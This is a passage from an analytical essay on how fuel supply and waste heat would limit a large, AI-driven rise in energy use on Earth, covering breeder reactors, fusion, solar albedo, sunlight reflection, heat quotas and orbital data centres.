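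Splitting every atom in a tonne of uranium would release about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules. Present reactors extract only about 0.6% of that because they mostly split uranium-235, a rare form of the metal. A breeder reactor could use nearly all of the metal because it also converts the common form, uranium-238, into plutonium and splits that. Engineers have built several breeders, but most have been expensive and many unreliable.

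Known deposits contain about 8 million tonnes of uranium that miners could extract at a tolerable cost. The oceans contain about 4.5 billion tonnes, but at only 3 milligrams per cubic metre of seawater. Running breeders at 20 PW would take about 8 million tonnes a year, some 130 times what mines produce now. Supplying that from the oceans would mean extracting the uranium from 2.4 million km³ of seawater annually, more than 50 times the flow of all the world's rivers. Ocean currents could carry the water past absorbent material without pumps, but researchers have so far recovered only small amounts of uranium this way.

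Ordinary rock could also supply nuclear fuel. A tonne of granite holds about 3 grams of uranium, from which a breeder reactor could get as much heat as burning eight or more tonnes of coal releases. Many rocks also contain several times as much thorium, which suitable reactors could turn into fuel. Fission could therefore supply a 1,000-fold rise in energy use for at least centuries, provided breeders work on a vast scale. Present reactors release about 1 TW of heat, according to Energy Education, so the industry would have to grow 20,000-fold.

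Fusion has the most fuel by far. A rough calculation supports Nachtrieb and Smith's estimate that deuterium could last 25 million years at 1,000 times present energy use. Seawater contains about 33 grams of deuterium per cubic metre, and complete fusion would release roughly 3.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> joules per kilogram of deuterium. The oceans hold 1.35 × 10<sup>18</sup> m³ of water, so their deuterium could supply 1.5 × 10<sup>31</sup> joules, enough for about 24 million years at 20 PW.

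But their estimate assumes reactors that run on deuterium alone, and most fusion projects plan to burn it with tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen that barely exists in nature. The reactors would have to make tritium from lithium, mainly from lithium-6, which makes up only about 7.6% of natural lithium. On that basis, at 20 PW, the lithium in known deposits would last only about four years, and the lithium in seawater about 9,000 years. Reactors that need only deuterium would avoid this limit but be harder to build, because deuterium fuses with itself much less readily than with tritium.

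Breeder reactors and fusion are thus the only sources apart from sunlight that could plausibly sustain a 100-fold rise for centuries, and they could sustain a 1,000-fold rise too if fuel were the only limit. But as Balbi and Lingam point out, nuclear reactions release energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in the planet, while most of the energy that solar panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway.

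## How waste heat limits energy use on Earth

The amount of energy people can safely use on Earth depends on how they produce it, because reactors add more heat to the planet than solar panels do.

### Why used energy turns into heat

*Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models* (Flanner, Lawrence and colleagues, 2009) follows the energy in coal from the power station to the customer. The station loses much of it as heat when it burns the coal, and the cables lose a little more. The rest does useful work, such as turning a motor or lighting a lamp, but it also becomes heat through friction in the motor and when the walls of the room absorb the lamp's light.

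A few uses of energy don't turn all of it into heat on Earth. Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, mentions two on his blog, Do the Math. Light sent into space carries its energy away, and a tall building stores the energy used to lift its materials, until someone demolishes it. Both amounts are tiny. A computer chip, by contrast, turns practically all its electricity into heat, whatever it calculates.

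Balbi and Lingam rightly count all the energy people use as waste heat. They say the actual share is somewhat less than 100% because part of the energy does work. That is true of a single engine, but the work soon turns into heat too. An efficient machine reduces waste heat only because it needs less energy for the same job.

The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. According to NASA Earth Observatory, the planet reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight and absorbs the rest, and its warm rocks, air and seas give off infrared radiation. This radiation rises with the fourth power of the absolute temperature, so a surface that is 1% warmer (about 3 °C, for the Earth) radiates about 4% more. If people add heat, the Earth warms until the extra radiation carries it away.

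### How much the Earth would warm

Balbi and Lingam turn this balance into a formula. Without any human heat, the sunlight that each square metre of the Earth absorbs equals the radiation that escapes:

$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A)=\tau\sigma T_0^4$$

Here *S* is the intensity of sunlight, 1,361 watts per square metre (W/m²), and dividing it by four averages it over the whole globe. *A* is the albedo, the share of sunlight that the planet reflects, which is 0.3. The left side is therefore 238 W/m². On the right, *T*<sub>0</sub> is the surface temperature, 288 kelvins (15 °C), and *σ* is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant. *τ* is the share of the surface's radiation that greenhouse gases let escape, about 61%.

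Human energy use adds *Q* watts per square metre to the left side, and the temperature rises to *T*:

$$\frac{S}{4}(1-A)+Q=\tau\sigma T^4$$

Dividing the second equation by the first removes *τ* and *σ*. Taking the fourth root then gives the warming, Δ*T*, as a fraction of the original temperature:

$$\frac{\Delta T}{T_0}=\left(1+\frac{4Q}{(1-A)S}\right)^{1/4}-1$$

At 100 times present use, people would release 2 PW of heat. Over the Earth's 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, that is 3.9 W/m², and the formula gives

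$$\Delta T = 288\times\left[\left(1+\frac{4\times3.9}{0.7\times1{,}361}\right)^{1/4}-1\right]\approx1.2\ \text{°C}$$

The formula leaves out climate feedbacks, because it holds the greenhouse effect and the albedo fixed. Warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker land and sea that absorb more sunlight. Climate scientists usually describe the combined effect by how much the Earth warms when carbon dioxide in the air doubles. Doubling it adds about 3.9 W/m² to the heat balance and eventually warms the Earth by about 3 °C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C. Each extra watt per square metre therefore causes about 0.77 °C of warming, two and a half times what the formula gives. The last column of the table uses the 0.77 °C figure.

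| Multiple of present use | Heat released | Heat per m² | Warming by the formula | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 TW | 0.4 W | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C |
| 100 | 2 PW | 3.9 W | 1.2 °C | 3 °C |
| 1,000 | 20 PW | 39 W | 11 °C | 30 °C |

These figures are for energy from sources other than sunlight, wind and water. They also measure heat rather than electricity. Generating 2 PW of nuclear electricity takes about 6 PW of heat, so it would warm the Earth about three times as much as the middle row shows.

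The waste heat from a 100-fold rise in energy use would warm the planet about as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide. Scientists have studied warming of that size for decades, so the estimate of 3 °C is fairly solid. The 30 °C in the bottom row is much less reliable because it assumes that feedbacks stay equally strong at ten times that heating, and they might well get stronger. Even if feedbacks added nothing, the 11 °C of warming given by the formula would be catastrophic.

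Today's waste heat is small compared with the heating from human greenhouse gas emissions. Balbi and Lingam put waste heat at 0.04 W/m², against 2.7 W/m² for the greenhouse gases people have added. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux* gives 0.028 W/m² for 2005, or about 1% of the greenhouse effect of human emissions. Waste heat would reach 2.7 W/m² at about 70 times present energy use.

### How much warming people could live with

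People cool themselves by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Balbi and Lingam cite a 2010 estimate by Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber that warming of about 12 °C would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals. But ecosystems might fail with much less warming. In models by Giovanni Strona and Corey Bradshaw that included how species depend on one another, rapid warming of about 6 °C was enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity.

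The table shows how much energy use would cause each amount of warming, again assuming none of it came from renewable sources. I have added 1 and 2 °C, which governments would be more likely to argue about.

| Warming from waste heat | Multiple of present use, by the formula | Multiple of present use, with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 85 | 33 |
| 2 °C | 170 | 66 |
| 6 °C | 520 | 200 |
| 12 °C | 1,100 | 400 |

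This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. If people accepted another 1 or 2 °C, the headroom for nuclear energy would be about 30- to 70-fold, far below the 1,100-fold that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated from sunlight. The nuclear range happens to be close to the 67-fold headroom they found for land.

The extreme case is a "moist greenhouse", in which so much water vapour reaches the upper atmosphere that sunlight breaks it apart and the planet slowly loses its oceans. Balbi and Lingam estimate that this would happen at an average surface temperature of about 330 K, give or take 10 K. Warming of 30 °C would bring the Earth to 318 K, so a 1,000-fold rise in nuclear energy use could come uncomfortably close to that range.

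Erdil and Besiroglu considered it "very unlikely" that fundamental physical limits would block explosive growth. Their examples of such limits include the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computing, but not the planet's heat balance. Their conclusion holds despite this omission, because it requires far less than a 1,000-fold rise in energy use. Their estimate of how much energy use could grow does not hold, at least for energy from reactors.

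The oceans would delay the warming, though not for long. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) uses 4.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules as the heat needed to warm the climate system by 1 °C. At 20 PW, people would release 6.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules a year, enough for about 1.3 °C of warming in the first year. At 2 PW, the initial rate would be 0.13 °C a year, and most of the warming would take a few decades to arrive. But an economy growing by 30% a year could go from 100 to 1,000 times present energy use in nine years, before people had felt the full effect of the hundredfold increase.

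Warming from waste heat would be quicker to reverse than warming from carbon dioxide, which stays in the air for centuries. If people switched off the reactors, the extra heating would stop at once and the Earth would begin to cool.

### Where the heat would be

Local waste heat can differ greatly from the global average because people use energy mostly where they live. UCAR puts waste heat in 2005 at 0.39 W/m² over the continental United States and 0.68 W/m² over western Europe, up to 40% of the local heating from carbon dioxide. A tenfold rise in world energy use would bring the average over the whole planet, oceans included, to the 2005 level for the continental United States.

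In *Integrating anthropogenic heat flux with global climate models*, Flanner used a climate model to test the effect of waste heat. Neither present waste heat nor the amount he projected for 2040 measurably warmed whole continents, but one scenario for 2100 warmed them by 0.4 to 0.9 °C. However, places where waste heat already exceeds 3 W/m² did warm significantly in the model, according to a longer extract from the abstract on Skeptical Science, a website about climate research. At 100 times present energy use, average waste heat across the entire Earth would exceed 3 W/m².

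Balbi and Lingam compared their formula with these simulations. For 1.2 W/m² of waste heat over the United States and western Europe, the formula gives 0.36 °C of warming, while Flanner's model gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. They call this good agreement, but it isn't a very strict test, because the formula describes the average for the whole planet, and winds carry heat out of a region.

If all the machines were on land, a 1,000-fold rise in energy use would release 135 W/m² of heat there, nearly three-quarters of the 185 W/m² of sunlight that reaches the ground. Nobody knows what weather that would produce. Zhang, Cai and Hu (2013), in *Energy consumption and the unexplained winter warming over northern Asia*, argue that even present waste heat could disturb the normal circulation of the air and change temperatures far away, although it amounts to only 0.3% of the heat that winds and currents carry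 out of the tropics. Waste heat would be more than a third of that natural flow at 100 times present energy use, and nearly four times as large at 1,000 times.

### Solar panels on bright and dark ground

A solar panel heats the planet only if it absorbs more sunlight than the surface beneath it did. Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on bright desert sand, which reflects 35 and absorbs 65. A panel over the sand reflects only 10 and absorbs 90. It turns 25 of these into electricity and the other 65 into heat, so the desert gets as much heat as before. But the electricity becomes heat wherever people use it, so the planet as a whole gains 25 units.

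In general, the extra heat for each unit of electricity is

$$\frac{\text{albedo of the ground}-\text{albedo of the panel}}{\text{efficiency of the panel}}$$

For the desert this is (0.35 − 0.10)/0.25, or 1. For the open sea, which reflects about 7% of sunlight, it is slightly negative because the panel reflects a little more than the water. The next table applies the rule to 2 PW of electricity and includes a nuclear plant for comparison. The albedos are typical values, and real surfaces vary a good deal.

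| Source of 2 PW of electricity | Albedo of the surface | Extra heat per unit of electricity | Extra heat per m² of the Earth | Warming with feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | – | 3 | 12 W | 9 °C |
| Panels on bright desert | 0.35 | 1 | 3.9 W | 3 °C |
| Panels on grassland | 0.20 | 0.4 | 1.6 W | 1.2 °C |
| Panels in place of dark forest | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.3 W | 0.2 °C |
| Panels on the open sea | 0.07 | −0.1 | −0.5 W | −0.4 °C |

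The rule slightly overstates the heating, because the air and clouds would have absorbed some of the light that bright ground reflects. It also leaves out the panels' other effects, such as the carbon released by cutting down a forest or the reduced evaporation from covering the sea. Generating 2 PW would take panels covering several times the area of the Sahara, which is more bright desert than the Earth has.

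More efficient solar panels would add less heat on bright desert ground: about 0.6 units per unit of electricity, instead of 1, if they reached 43% efficiency, the theoretical limit for perovskite on silicon.

Balbi and Lingam instead find that perfectly black panels would add heat equal to 30% of the power they collect. They assume that the panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy, which makes the extra heat per unit of useful energy look too small. But they also use the whole planet's albedo, 0.3, which makes it look too large, because air and clouds reflect most of that light before it can reach a panel on the ground. The surface reflects only 25 of the 185 W/m² it receives, or about 14%.

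These corrections matter most when total energy use is very large. Panels on all the Earth's land could produce about 340 times present energy use. Land reflects about a quarter of the sunlight that reaches it, partly because of snow and ice, so the panels would add roughly 0.6 units of heat per unit of electricity. The added heat would be about 4 PW, or 8 W/m², enough to cause about 6 °C of warming with feedbacks. Solar power on land could therefore cause dangerous warming before panels covered all the land.

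Producing 20 PW would take solar panels on 85% of the planet, most of them at sea. If the panels reflected 10% of the sunlight, they would add about 5.5 W/m² of heat, one-seventh of what 20 PW of nuclear heat would add, and warm the Earth by about 4 °C. If they reflected only 5%, they would add about 13 W/m² and warm it by about 10 °C. Because small changes in reflectivity matter this much, manufacturers would have good reason to build panels that reflect the infrared light the panels can't use.

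Wind turbines, dams and tidal plants add almost no extra heat, because friction would have turned the same energy into heat anyway.

### Solar farms the size of the Sahara

Climate models can include effects that the albedo rule leaves out, and several research groups have used them to study solar farms in the Sahara. In one of the best-known studies, published in *Science* in 2018, Yan Li, Eugenia Kalnay and colleagues simulated wind and solar farms covering the whole desert, about 9 million km², and included how plants would respond. The solar farms produced about 79 TW of electricity on average, roughly four times the energy people use now, and the wind farms produced 3 TW.

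The solar farms alone warmed the desert by about 1 °C. Warmer ground makes air rise, which draws in moist air from the sea and brings rain. With wind and solar farms together, rainfall more than doubled. The largest increases came in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the desert. The rain let plants grow, and plants are darker than sand, so the ground absorbed still more sunlight. The heating therefore depends on the plants around the panels as well as on the panels themselves.

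In a 2021 study, Zhengyao Lu and colleagues simulated how solar panels in the Sahara would affect the global climate. In the model, covering 20% of the desert warmed it by 1.5 °C and the world by 0.16 °C, while covering 50% warmed it by 2.5 °C and the world by 0.39 °C. The Arctic warmed more than the tropics, and shifting rain belts brought drought to the Amazon.

The albedo rule gives about 0.2 and 0.5 °C of global warming for the same two areas, if the panels leave no gaps. These figures are close enough to suggest that the rule is useful for global averages. But it can't predict regional effects such as a drought in the Amazon, which might cause problems long before the rise in average temperature did.

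Balbi and Lingam cite some studies in which solar farms warmed their surroundings and others in which they cooled them. Both results are possible because panels send away part of the energy they absorb as electricity. On fairly dark ground, a farm can export more energy than it gains by reflecting less sunlight.

### History of the argument

According to Balbi and Lingam, the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko calculated in 1961 that if energy use kept growing at its then-current rate, the heat it released would be comparable with the heat from the Sun in less than 200 years. That requires growth of about 5% a year, which was realistic at the time, but energy use has grown much more slowly since then.

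The astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner applied the same reasoning to other planets in 1975. If every technological civilization uses more and more energy, waste heat might limit how long any of them can last. Carl Sagan and his student Eric Chaisson often discussed the survival of civilizations in this way, according to Common Dreams (2009). During a 2007 seminar on climate change, Chaisson roughly calculated how long new sources of energy would take to heat the planet. According to Balbi and Lingam, he published an estimate of about 10 °C of warming in 350 years.

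The 2008 blog post *Limits to clean energy* explains why most people didn't worry about waste heat. It calculates that if everyone used as much energy as Americans, the extra heat would be only about a third of a watt per square metre. The true figure is about half that, since 8.2 billion people using 10 kW each would release 0.16 W/m². Chaisson replied that economies do not stop growing at the American level. If a healthy economy must grow by at least 1% a year, and energy use grows with output, waste heat will eventually exceed any limit.

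Murphy (2022), in *Limits to economic growth*, calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in just over 400 years. He uses this to show that growth in energy use must end, not to predict that the oceans will boil. He says that waste heat is not a bigger problem than carbon dioxide, and that the world economy will not plausibly grow enough to make it a real concern.

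That was a sensible judgement about an economy growing at 2 or 3% a year, where people can reasonably ignore waste heat for now because populations are levelling off and there are centuries to change course. But if growth were explosive, at 30% a year, energy use would rise as much in 36 years as it does in four centuries at Murphy's rate. Anyone who expects AI to cause and sustain growth like that should take waste heat seriously.

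### Predictions of a heat limit for AI

Several papers from 2026 predict that heat will soon limit AI. *Autocatalytic knowledge dynamics in the AI era* (2026) argues that if AI produces knowledge on a planetary scale, the Earth's ability to shed heat will become the limiting factor, and that carbon-free energy offers only temporary relief. The claim about carbon-free energy is right for nuclear power but mostly wrong for solar panels on dark surfaces. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, make the same general argument but accept that solar and wind power are "thermodynamically safe".

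Their sequel contains a much more alarming claim, that the world has less than 6.5 years before it crosses a critical threshold. They assume that the Earth can warm by another 0.3 °C before it reaches 1.5 °C above its preindustrial temperature. Multiplying this by the heat capacity of the climate system gives 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules. They then divide by the heat that the Earth now gains each year, 1.36 W/m² or 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules:

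$$\frac{1.42\times10^{23}}{2.19\times10^{22}}\approx6.5\ \text{years}$$

The arithmetic is correct, but almost none of the heat comes from AI. The Earth is gaining heat mainly because greenhouse gases stop it from escaping, as Zhu and Zhu say, and they call the heat from AI "currently a minor factor". All the world's data centres release about 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> joules a year, less than a hundredth of 1% of the heat the planet gains. At that rate, they would take about 80,000 years to release 1.42 × 10<sup>23</sup> joules.

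Zhu and Zhu also describe a scenario in which uncontrolled growth of AI shortens the countdown to four or five years. AI would have to release an average of 200 to 430 TW over that whole period. This is at least ten times humanity's current total energy use, and data centres now use 0.055 TW. Even the most optimistic forecasts of AI progress do not suggest that anyone could build power plants that fast.

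The threshold is also doubtful. Governments chose the 1.5 °C limit as a target because risks rise with temperature, and scientists do not expect the global ecosystem to collapse as soon as the world passes it. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026) repeats the figure of 6.5 years and describes the entire annual gain of 2.19 × 10<sup>22</sup> joules as "waste heat". But that gain is about 35 times the energy people use in a year, so waste heat can account for only a small part of it.

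In a more careful argument, Nachtrieb and Smith set a heat limit of 100 °C, which they call the "Kelvin limit". Earth would reach it after *k*/*r* years, where *r* is the annual growth rate of energy use and *k* measures how far away the limit is. They calculate that *k* is about 10, so at 15% growth a year the limit is about 67 years away.

I can reproduce their *k* only by starting from 255 K (−18 °C), the temperature the Earth would have without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual surface temperature, 288 K, gives a *k* of 9.3 and a limit 62 years away, so the mistake changes little.

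The growth rate matters more. Nachtrieb and Smith take their rate of 15% a year from the recent growth of data centres, which used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and apply it to all the energy people use, 633 exajoules a year. If only data centres grew at that rate, starting from 55 GW, they would take about 100 years to heat the Earth to the boiling point. The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) wrongly assumes that Nachtrieb and Smith's calculation covers only the energy that runs data centres.

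The post is right that the Earth would become uninhabitable long before it boiled. With feedbacks included, energy use would have to rise to about 400 times its present level to warm the Earth by 12 °C. If all energy use grew by 15% a year, it would reach that level in about 40 years. At the past year's growth rate of 1.7%, it would take about 350 years. Waste heat therefore does limit energy use, but AI will bring us to that limit within decades only if it transforms the whole economy, not just because companies are building a lot of data centres.

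### Dividing up the heat

Carl Shulman thinks heat, rather than fuel, would limit nuclear power. He told 80,000 Hours that people could build enough fission plants to produce an enormous amount of energy, but that with too many of them "eventually the oceans would boil". The introduction to the interview calls waste heat the physical limit on Earth that is "toughest to engineer your way out of". That seems right for reactors, but for solar power on land, the area available is just as serious a constraint. People might also get around the heat limit by reflecting sunlight or moving machines into space.

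A limit on heat would create a political problem similar to the one posed by climate change. A country that built more reactors would keep all the output, while the whole world would share the warming. Shulman suggests that governments might agree on quotas or credits for releasing heat. They could divide these by population, by past economic output, more or less equally between countries, or by some mixture.

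A country's share of energy use would depend heavily on how governments divided the waste heat. If the world accepted 1 °C of warming from waste heat, it could use about 660 TW. Equal shares would give each person 80 kW, eight times what an average American uses now. The United States has about 4% of the world's people and uses about a sixth of its energy, so it would get 28 TW if governments divided the total by population, but 110 TW if they divided it by present energy use. Shulman expects that quotas based partly on population could make wealth more equal, because even a country with little land or fuel would own a valuable quota.

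A fair system would also have to treat energy sources differently. For each unit of electricity, a reactor would need credits for about three units of heat, a solar farm in a bright desert for about one, and a floating solar farm perhaps for none. Cheating would be fairly hard to hide, because governments could estimate a reactor's heat from its fuel use and satellites could measure how much sunlight a solar farm reflects. Getting countries to agree would be much harder than monitoring them, especially if they were competing to grow.

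## Reflecting sunlight or moving machines into space

The two main ways around the heat limit are to reflect some of the sunlight that now warms the planet and to move energy-using machines into space.

### How much sunlight people would have to reflect

The Earth absorbs roughly 240 W/m² of sunlight. People would have to reflect 1.6% of it to cancel the 3.9 W/m² of heat from a 100-fold rise in nuclear energy use, and 16% to cancel the 39 W/m² from a 1,000-fold rise.

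The heat balance that Balbi and Lingam use also gives the change in albedo. The temperature stays the same if the drop in absorbed sunlight equals the added heat *Q*:

$$\Delta A=\frac{4Q}{S}$$

With *S* at 1,361 W/m², the Earth's albedo would have to rise from 0.30 to 0.31 in the 100-fold case and to 0.41 in the 1,000-fold case.

Whitening the ground is the simplest method, but it takes a lot of land. White paint might raise the albedo of ordinary land by 0.6. Since 185 W/m² of sunlight reaches the surface, painted land would reflect an extra 111 W/m², and roughly three-quarters of that would escape to space. Cancelling 2 PW of heat would take about 24 million km² of white ground, the area of North America. Cancelling 20 PW would take 240 million km², which is more land than the Earth has. Painting all the urban land in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate would offset the heat from only about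 six times present energy use.

Particles in the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather, could shade the whole planet without using any land. In 1991 the eruption of Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 17 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide there. The gas formed a haze of fine droplets that cooled the world by about 0.5 °C the following year.

But sulphur becomes less effective as people add more, because the droplets merge into larger ones that reflect less light and fall out sooner. Ulrike Niemeier and Claudia Timmreck simulated this in 2015, with injections of up to 100 million tonnes of sulphur a year. The curve they fitted to their results implies that offsetting 3.9 W/m² would take about 25 million tonnes a year, as much as three Pinatubo eruptions. Even 100 million tonnes a year would offset only about 8 W/m². So sulphur might cancel the heat from a 100-fold or perhaps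 a 200-fold rise in energy use, but not a 1,000-fold rise.

A shade in space has no such limit. In 2006 the astronomer Roger Angel proposed placing trillions of thin, transparent discs, each weighing about a gram, near the point between the Earth and the Sun where gravity from both would let them keep pace with the Earth. Together they would weigh about 20 million tonnes and deflect 1.8% of the sunlight. Blocking 16% would take about nine times as many. Nobody has built anything like this, and the discs would have to steer themselves for decades.

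### Side effects and sudden failure

Climate scientists have mostly studied reflection as a way to offset warming from greenhouse gases. In 2013 Ben Kravitz and colleagues compared 12 climate models in which a dimmer Sun offset a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, which causes about twice the heating of the 100-fold case. The average temperature returned almost to normal, but the poles stayed 0.8 °C too warm and the tropics became 0.3 °C too cool. Simone Tilmes and colleagues found that rainfall in the same simulations fell by about 4.5% worldwide and by 5 to 7% in several monsoon regions. Sulphur, unlike a shade in space, would also damage the ozone layer.

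These results are only a rough guide to waste heat, because people would release it in particular places. Suppose a 1,000-fold rise in energy use added 135 W/m² of heat to the land, and a shade removed 39 W/m² everywhere. The shade would offset the added heat for the planet as a whole, but the land would gain 96 W/m² while the oceans lost 39 W/m². That could greatly change winds and rainfall, even if the average temperature stayed the same.

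If the reflection stopped, the warming it had offset would occur quickly. Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira calculated in 2007 that suddenly ending a large programme could warm the world up to 20 times faster than it was warming then. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that people tend to overstate this danger. Particles take months to fall out of the stratosphere, so governments would have time to restart the programme, and they could keep spare equipment ready.

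People could also stop the heating by shutting down the reactors, but that would be very hard in an economy that depended on them, and at 20 PW the Earth would warm by more than 1 °C in the first year. Reflection therefore seems a plausible way to support a 100-fold rise in energy use, but reckless for a 1,000-fold rise.

### Using the energy somewhere else

The Sun gives off far more energy than the Earth could ever use. In *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*, a paper from Google, Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) put the Sun's output at 3.86 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. The Earth intercepts one part in 2.2 billion of that. This agrees with what Shulman told 80,000 Hours, that the rest of the solar system has about 2 billion times as much solar energy and capacity to shed heat as the Earth.

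Computing is the easiest activity to move into space, because data can travel by radio or laser. A satellite can receive a question and send back a drug design. Farms in space would have to send down millions of tonnes of food, and housing has to be where people live.

Moving only the power stations into space would not help much, because people would still use the beamed power on the ground, where it becomes heat. Allowing for a 10% loss at the receiving station, each unit of electricity would add about 1.1 units of heat, less than a fission plant adds but more than solar panels on grassland do. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues favour computing in orbit for the more practical reason that nobody has found a good way to get the power down.

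Moving computers into space would spare the Earth more heat if computing made up a larger share of the economy's energy use. On Binder's central assumptions, the computers needed to replace today's workforce would use less than 2% of the energy in an automated copy of today's economy. Moving them all to space would leave nearly all the energy use on Earth, in places such as furnaces, vehicles and buildings. At the high end of the estimates for matching a brain, computers would use about 60% of the energy, and moving them would more than double how large the economy could grow within the same limit on heat.

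### Orbital data centres in late 2026

A few small computers are already working in orbit. The startup Starcloud launched an Nvidia H100, a powerful AI chip, in November 2025 and used it to run and train language models, according to The Next Web. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* reports that China's Three-Body Computing Constellation has 12 satellites and has run an Alibaba model. Google could launch its first satellites in 2027, according to *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026).

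The plans are much larger. On 25 November 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses radio frequencies in the United States, approved up to a million data-centre satellites for Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. The deadlines are one satellite by 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040 (Smith, 2026, *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*). Starcloud has applied for 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600, according to SpaceWar.

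SpaceX's first design, AI1, would supply its computers with an average of 120 kW, about as much as one rack of AI chips uses on the ground (TechSpot). A million of these satellites would use 120 GW, which is twice what all data centres use now but 0.6% of the world's primary energy. SpaceX called the project a "first step" towards a civilization that can harness the Sun's full power, according to an FCC notice (2026). The Sun's output is about 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> times larger than 120 GW.

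Orbit is attractive because satellites that follow the line between day and night can stay in sunlight almost continuously. Their panels collect up to eight times as much energy a year as panels at middle latitudes on Earth, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. They also fired protons at Google's AI chips to imitate radiation in space. The memory, the most sensitive part, began to show irregularities at nearly three times the dose expected over five years.

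### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Space is cold, but a vacuum carries no heat away, so a satellite can cool itself only by radiating. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the power that a surface of area *A* radiates at absolute temperature *T*:

$$P=\varepsilon F\sigma A T^4$$

Here *σ* is 5.67 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, *ε* measures how well the surface radiates and *F* allows for objects that block its view of space. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, uses 0.90 and 0.85 for these, with a radiator at 350 K (77 °C). Each square metre then sheds

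$$0.90\times0.85\times5.67\times10^{-8}\times350^4\approx651\ \text{W}$$

A 1 GW data centre would need about 1.5 km² of radiator if each square metre gives off 651 watts. Turyshev's fuller calculation includes the power for pumps and other equipment, and the heat that the radiator absorbs from the Sun and the Earth. It gives 2.5 km² of radiator and 5.6 km² of solar panels.

A hotter radiator can be much smaller. Raising its temperature by 10%, to 385 K, cuts the ideal area by almost a third. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator for heat to flow out of them, and hotter chips waste more power and wear out sooner.

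Cooling machines in space is therefore physically possible, but limited by the size and weight of the equipment. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the back of the solar panels, so that a single sheet collects the light, does the computing and sheds the heat.

### Mass and launches

Estimates of satellite mass range from 10 to 59 kg per kilowatt. Musk has spoken of 100 kW per tonne, or 10 kg/kW. SpaceX advertises about 70 kW per tonne for its AI1 satellite, or 14 kg/kW. Turyshev estimates 34 to 59 kg/kW from the performance of existing equipment. The table assumes that each launch of Starship, SpaceX's large reusable rocket, carries 100 tonnes. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) assumes about 200 tonnes, which would halve the number of launches.

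| Mass per kW | 1 GW | 1 TW | 20 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg | 10,000 t, 100 launches | 10 million t, 100,000 launches | 200 billion t, 2 billion launches |
| 14 kg | 14,000 t, 140 launches | 14 million t, 140,000 launches | 280 billion t, 2.8 billion launches |
| 40 kg | 40,000 t, 400 launches | 40 million t, 400,000 launches | 800 billion t, 8 billion launches |

Satellites in low orbit last only about five years, so they would have to be replaced that often. At 14 kg/kW, maintaining 1 TW would take 28,000 launches a year, or 77 a day. Musk's goal is to launch a million tonnes a year. Even if SpaceX achieved it, the fleet would level off at 350 GW on AI1's figures, because every new satellite would then be replacing an old one.

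Launching on Falcon 9, SpaceX's main rocket today, costs about $3,400 per kilogram. At that price, launching 1 GW of AI1 satellites would cost $48 billion, about as much as building a 1 GW data centre on the ground. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues project a price of $200 per kilogram by about 2035, which would reduce the launch cost to $2.8 billion. They assume that the price keeps falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles, and that Starship flies about 180 times a year. *Is Starmind Realistic?* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Starship first put satellites into orbit in September 2026, so the projection depends on a rocket with a very short record.

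Launching a sunshade would take far less mass than launching the machines. Angel's 20 million tonnes of discs would offset about 2 PW of heat, while satellites able to use 2 PW would weigh 28 billion tonnes. A space industry able to put 1 TW of computing into orbit could therefore probably launch a shade large enough to cancel the heat from a 100-fold rise in energy use on the ground.

### The case against orbital computing

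Electricity is a small part of a data centre's cost, so free sunlight in orbit would save relatively little. Van Berkel estimates that a 1 GW centre for AI costs $35 to 60 billion to build and uses about $0.6 billion of energy a year. Over a satellite's five-year life, free power would save $3 billion, but launching the satellites at $200 per kilogram would cost nearly as much. The owner would still have to pay for the satellites, and nobody could replace a failed chip.

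Turyshev calculates that at 40 kg/kW, orbit can match the ground on cost only if building and launching a satellite costs no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total, before communications and operations. At AI1's advertised weight, the limit would be about $700 to $2,900 per kilogram, so a lot depends on whether SpaceX can make satellites that light.

Training large AI models in orbit would be harder still, because thousands of chips must constantly exchange results. Van Berkel compares the number of links between the two halves of an 8,000-rack network. A data centre on the ground has at least 4,000, a flat grid of satellites about 89 and a cube of satellites 400. He concludes that answering users' questions from orbit may be feasible, but training the largest models there is unlikely to be competitive.

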